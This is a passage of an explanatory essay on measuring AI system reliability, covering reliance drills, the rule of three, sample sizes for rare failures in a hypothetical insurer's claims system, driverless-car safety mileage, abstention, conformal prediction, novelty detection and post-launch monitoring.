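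People could also commit to a judgement before they see the system's answer. Of these studies, ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing this in practice, and its results are encouraging. But the approach saves little time when the system is meant to do the thinking, because a consultant who drafts a summary before asking a model for one has already done the work. It could also make people defend their first answer, which may be why doctors didn't benefit more from GPT-4.

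In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose "reliance drills", which test whether staff notice planted errors. An investigator secretly alters an AI system's output or instructs it to give a convincing wrong answer. Staff pass if they report the error; if they accept it, they get a warning at first, then training if they keep failing. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

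Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that one would have solved better without it, so an investigator running a drill has to choose an error that staff could have avoided by working alone. The investigator must also be able to stop the drill before it harms anyone. Hunter and colleagues think that in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, drills are safe only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills could make employees anxious, lead them to distrust good advice or push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors.

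Their paper argues for drills but doesn't report a trial of them, so whether drills reduce over-reliance is an open question. Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms into a hospital's work, which shows that test cases can be planted in a real workplace. Their result suggests that the number of planted errors matters. Frequent drills may keep staff alert, but the drill results would then overstate how many errors staff catch when errors are rare.

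A few planted errors aren't enough to measure one person's catch rate precisely. Somebody who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. Pooling results across a team gives a better estimate. For example, 35 catches out of 50 would put the team's rate between about 55% and 82%. That estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. To find out whether its staff would notice the software rejecting a valid new label, the drinks factory would have had to plant that kind of error rather than ordinary miscounts. Testing for omission errors is harder, because the investigator has to suppress a correct alert and trust that someone will step in if the staff don't notice.

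## What measurements would support a calibrated view

Suppose an insurer receives 50,000 home claims a year and wants an AI system to settle them. Most are routine, such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles. About 2% are novel to the system, such as the first claims under a new policy wording or a fire started by a type of battery that barely appears in its training data. The system could reach the vendor's advertised 98% accuracy while failing on 30% of the novel claims.

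### Defining the classes before testing

The insurer should first write down what makes a claim novel. The definition might include any type of loss that appears fewer than 50 times in the training data, any policy wording introduced after that data ends, and any region the data doesn't cover. If the vendor won't describe the training data, the insurer can use its own records as a rough substitute. The insurer also has to define a failure, for instance as a wrong refusal or a payment more than 5% off the correct amount. Two experienced adjusters can establish the correct amount by working separately, without seeing the system's answer.

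Fixing these definitions early prevents people from reclassifying awkward cases afterwards. If the system fails on ten of 1,000 routine claims and somebody then decides that five of those ten were unusual, the routine failure rate roughly halves even though the system hasn't changed.

Suppose the insurer now tests 1,000 randomly chosen claims. The system fails on 10 of the 980 routine ones and 6 of the 20 novel ones. The routine failure rate is 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.9%. The novel rate is 30%, but its interval runs from 12% to 54%. The overall rate of 1.6% looks precise only because nearly all the claims were routine.

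### The rule of three

A test with no failures also leaves uncertainty. If the true failure rate is *p* and the claims are independent of one another:

chance of no failures in *n* claims = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

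This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. The paper gives the rule for samples larger than 30. For 20 failure-free claims, the exact limit is 14%.

To show that the novel failure rate is below 1%, the insurer needs about 300 novel claims without a failure. Novel claims make up 2% of the ordinary mix, so it would have to examine about 15,000 claims to find that many, and each failure raises the number needed.

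| Failures on novel claims | Novel claims needed for a limit of 1% | Ordinary claims needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 23,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 31,400 |
| 3 | 773 | about 38,700 |

The insurer can avoid most of this work by oversampling novel claims. It received about 1,000 last year, so it can pull 300 from its files. The failure rate across such a test would overstate the everyday rate, so the insurer has to weight the failure rates for routine and novel claims by their real shares, 98% and 2%.

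A strict test will also reject some good systems. A system that fails on only 0.3% of novel claims has a 59% chance of failing at least once in 299 claims.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred claims from one storm amount to far fewer than 300 separate tests, because the system may handle them all the same way. References from other customers can overlap too. Nine of the 34 sepsis studies that Lee and colleagues pooled used the same public database of intensive-care patients.

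### How many miles would show that driverless cars are safe

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers.

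Estimating the failure rate itself takes much longer. A count of *x* failures varies by chance by about √*x*, so the 95% margin is 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, *x* has to be about 96. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
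| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required. They also warned that the death rate for human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and it had since fallen.

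Young (2020) disagrees in *Automated Driving System Safety*, arguing that fleets in California, the United States and China need to drive miles "only in the millions". His figure for Sweden, where fatal crashes are rarer, is 1.9 billion miles. But a failure-free record can't by itself support a requirement far below 275 million miles. After ten million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

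Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. A fleet can therefore drive that far, but only after release. The total isn't enough to settle the question about deaths, because even one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

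The rule also helps with smaller claims. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. The upper limit on the cars' rate of such crashes is 3/5.4, or 0.56 per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 0.23. Across all five areas, however, Waymo reports about three such crashes against an expected 50 for human drivers, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

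The insurer also cannot get a tight estimate if failures are rare. If the system fails on 1% of novel claims, the insurer would need 9,600 novel claims, nearly ten years' worth, to see 96 failures. Showing that the failure rate is below an acceptable limit is more practical.

### Past claims, then live ones

The insurer can start with its own files. It should test the system on claims from after the training data ends and on claims from regions the data doesn't cover, and report those results separately. Two adjusters should decide the test claims afresh, because the original adjusters made mistakes too, and customers who accepted a wrong refusal left no record of the error.

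The next step is a silent trial, in which the system records a decision on each live claim before an adjuster settles it as usual, without seeing that decision. Reviewers then examine every disagreement, plus a random sample of agreements, since the system and the adjuster can both be wrong. Fifteen weeks would provide about 15,000 claims, 300 of them novel. The trial also tests the system on claims with missing photographs and half-completed forms, gaps that somebody may have filled in the archived versions.

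A silent trial puts no customer at risk, but it can't show what happens once people act on the output. Adjusters may defer to the system, and fraudsters may learn which descriptions get claims paid. Lee and colleagues therefore rank evidence by how close it comes to real use. A developer's own past data ranks lowest, followed by past data from elsewhere, then live observation, with comparisons of results after deployment and randomised trials at the top. Most of the sepsis studies they pooled used past data. An insurer could move up this ranking by randomly assigning small claims to the system or to an adjuster.

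### Repeated runs and reworded claims

During these tests, the insurer should run each claim several times. Five runs of 300 novel claims measure outcome consistency, but they don't count as 1,500 cases under the rule of three, because the system may make the same mistake all five times.

It should also reword each claim without changing the facts. A formal letter, a hurried text message and a translation could all describe the same burst pipe. Rabanser and colleagues also count translations as rewordings, and give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as requests an agent should treat alike.

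These tests take little work because nobody has to know the correct decision in advance. If the system pays one version of a claim and refuses another with the same facts, at least one decision is wrong. Matching decisions prove much less, since they could all be wrong.

### Costs, and the people replaced

The insurer also needs to know how often its adjusters fail on the same claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure costs $200 on a routine claim and $5,000 on a novel one, because novel claims are larger and more likely to end in court. The silent trial covers 14,700 routine claims and 300 novel ones. The system fails on 1% of the routine claims and 30% of the novel ones, while the adjusters fail on 3% and 10%.

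| Who settles the claims | Routine failures | Novel failures | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System settles all | 147 | 90 | $479,400 |
| Adjusters settle all | 441 | 30 | $238,200 |
| System settles routine, adjusters settle novel | 147 | 30 | $179,400 |

The system makes half as many errors as the adjusters, but its errors cost twice as much. Dividing the work between them costs least, provided there is a way to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

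The AI system and the people need to be judged on the same claims because some claims are harder than others. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.44 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.12 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its own cars drive. The comparison also has to include cases that only the people got right. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model gave correct warnings a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, depending on the hospital. Those medians cover only patients the model caught, so they don't show how many patients clinicians recognised but the model missed.

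Upper limits on error rates are poor inputs for a cost comparison. If the system had settled all 300 novel claims correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would be 1%, but the actual rate would probably be much lower. An insurer that compared this limit with its adjusters' measured error rate of 0.5% could reject the better option. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can lead to such mistakes, and recommends using the full range of plausible rates, informed by what is already known. The result depends on the starting assumption. If all rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 300 successes is 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, gives about half that.

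*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining limits makes them even more pessimistic. Suppose a claim passes through three stages, each with 300 failure-free tests. Adding the three 1% limits gives 3%. But if the stages' failure rates added up to 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests at every stage would be about one in 8,000. The correct 95% limit for the sum is 1%.

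### Letting the system abstain

The insurer can divide the work by having the system refer claims to an adjuster when its confidence is low. To test this, the insurer ranks the test claims by the system's confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident half, then the most confident 60%, and so on. Plotting error rate against the share of claims handled gives an abstention curve. The curve starts low and rises if the system makes fewer errors when it is more confident. A flat curve means that referrals create work for adjusters without lowering the error rate on the claims the system keeps. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests would have an almost flat curve.

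The insurer needs a separate curve for novel claims, because most claims are routine and a curve for all of them together can be misleading. In the test of 1,000 claims, the system failed on 10 routine claims and 6 novel ones. Suppose it refers the 100 claims it is least sure of, and these include seven of the routine failures but only one of the novel ones. The error rate among the remaining 900 claims falls from 1.6% to 0.9%, but five of the eight remaining failures are on novel claims, and at $5,000 each they account for nearly all the cost.

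It should choose the cutoff on one set of claims and measure the result on another, since a cutoff will look better on the claims it was chosen to fit than on others. It also needs enough adjusters to handle a surge in referrals. A storm could produce hundreds at once, as San Francisco's power cut did for Waymo's remote staff.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each answer so that the ranges contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To build one for payments, the insurer takes 99 recent claims that played no part in training and records how far the system's estimate was from the correct payment in each. The 90th smallest of these errors might be $400. For a new claim that the system values at $2,000, the range is then $1,600 to $2,400. The insurer could pay automatically when the whole range is acceptable, and refer the claim otherwise.

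The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new claim comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any system, but a poor one will produce ranges too wide to use.

It requires the old and new claims to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. A new kind of fire breaks this condition. If the system's errors on such fires are usually larger than on burst pipes, the new error will tend to rank near the top, and the range may almost never contain the right payment, with nothing in the calculation to indicate the problem.

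Even when the mix stays the same, the 90% is an average over all claims. Ranges that contained the right payment for 92% of routine claims and for none of the novel ones would still meet the target. The insurer can calculate separate ranges from 99 past novel claims, which helps with kinds of novelty that have occurred before.

### Detecting unfamiliar claims

A novelty detector measures how unlike the training data each claim is, for example by its distance from the most similar past claims. Suppose it flags 80% of novel claims and 5% of routine ones. In an ordinary week, it flags 16 of the 20 novel claims and 49 of the 980 routine ones. About a quarter of the flagged claims are novel, but adjusters see most of the novel ones by reading 65 claims instead of 1,000. Of the four novel claims the detector misses, the AI system would fail on about one.

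To measure the 80%, the insurer can remove every claim of one kind, such as hail damage, from the detector's training data and then check what share of those claims it flags. The result may not hold for other kinds of claim. An unfamiliar letterhead can make an easy claim look strange. If new policy wording changes the right payment for a burst pipe, the claim still looks like any other burst pipe claim, so a detector that compares only descriptions of damage can't find the change, which is called concept shift.

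Using the system's own confidence as the detector is simpler but can fail badly. One image network labelled an abstract pattern a guitar with high confidence, so this detector would have missed the pattern.

### Monitoring after launch

The insurer can start by letting the system pay small claims and keep auditing a random sample. Complaints aren't enough, because few customers report an overpayment. If the insurer audits 100 claims a week and 1.6% usually fail, five or more failures will occur by chance about once a year, so five is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. But 100 random claims include only about two novel ones, so the insurer should also audit more of the claims the detector flags. Where adjusters review the system's decisions, the insurer can use reliance drills to test whether they notice errors.

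A count of failures measures reliability only when divided by the amount of work done. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's view that the current American reporting system offers no practical way to keep comparing automated vehicles with human drivers as fleets grow. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and they must report contacts too minor for most drivers to tell the police about. The insurer should therefore record how many claims of each kind the system handled, and apply the same definition of failure to the system and to its own adjusters.

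Near misses, such as an adjuster stopping a wrong refusal before the letter goes out, can provide earlier warning than losses. Near-miss reports also need to give the total number of cases, because forty near misses among 20,000 roof claims are less worrying than ten among 50 battery fires. After a serious loss, investigators will nearly always find earlier near misses that look like warnings, so they should check how often similar ones were not followed by a loss.

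Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence accumulates. They suggest that developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability during the pilots.

### What no test can cover

Three hundred successes on novel claims are evidence about novel claims like those 300. They provide no limit for a kind of claim that nobody thought to include. The insurer can at least estimate how often such claims will arrive, using a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

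share of future claims of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / claims seen

If 30 kinds of loss appear exactly once among 10,000 past claims, about 0.3% of future claims will be of kinds not yet seen, or about 150 a year. The estimate assumes that future claims follow the same pattern as past ones, and it can't be used to predict how the system will handle the new kinds. For these claims, the insurer has to limit the damage in advance by capping automatic payments, leaving refusals to people and keeping enough adjusters to take over if it switches the system off.

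### Whether the testing costs too much

All this testing costs money and delays the benefits of a good system. Kalra and Paddock point out that if a test wrongly shows driverless cars to be no improvement on human drivers, it could prolong the risks those drivers pose. They note that fewer miles of test driving might be enough if society accepted cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers.

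Some of the cost is avoidable. If two adjusters each spend 20 minutes per claim on 15,000 ordinary claims, at $60 an hour, the review costs $600,000. If they each spend an hour per claim on 300 novel claims from the files, it costs $36,000.

How much further measurement is worth doing depends on what the system may do without a person and how much harm a failure would cause. Software that drafts letters for an adjuster to rewrite needs little more than a trial. If the software pays claims of up to $500 automatically, 60 novel claims without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate for such claims at 5%. With 1,000 novel claims a year, that would mean at most 50 wrong payments, costing no more than $25,000. Letting it refuse claims for burnt-down houses would require far stronger evidence. For an extreme case, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of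 one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate by flying alone.

Small organisations take longer to collect enough novel cases. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year sees about 40 novel ones and would need more than seven years to collect 300 of them. It could pool cases with other insurers, if their claims are similar enough, or have its adjusters keep handling the novel ones.
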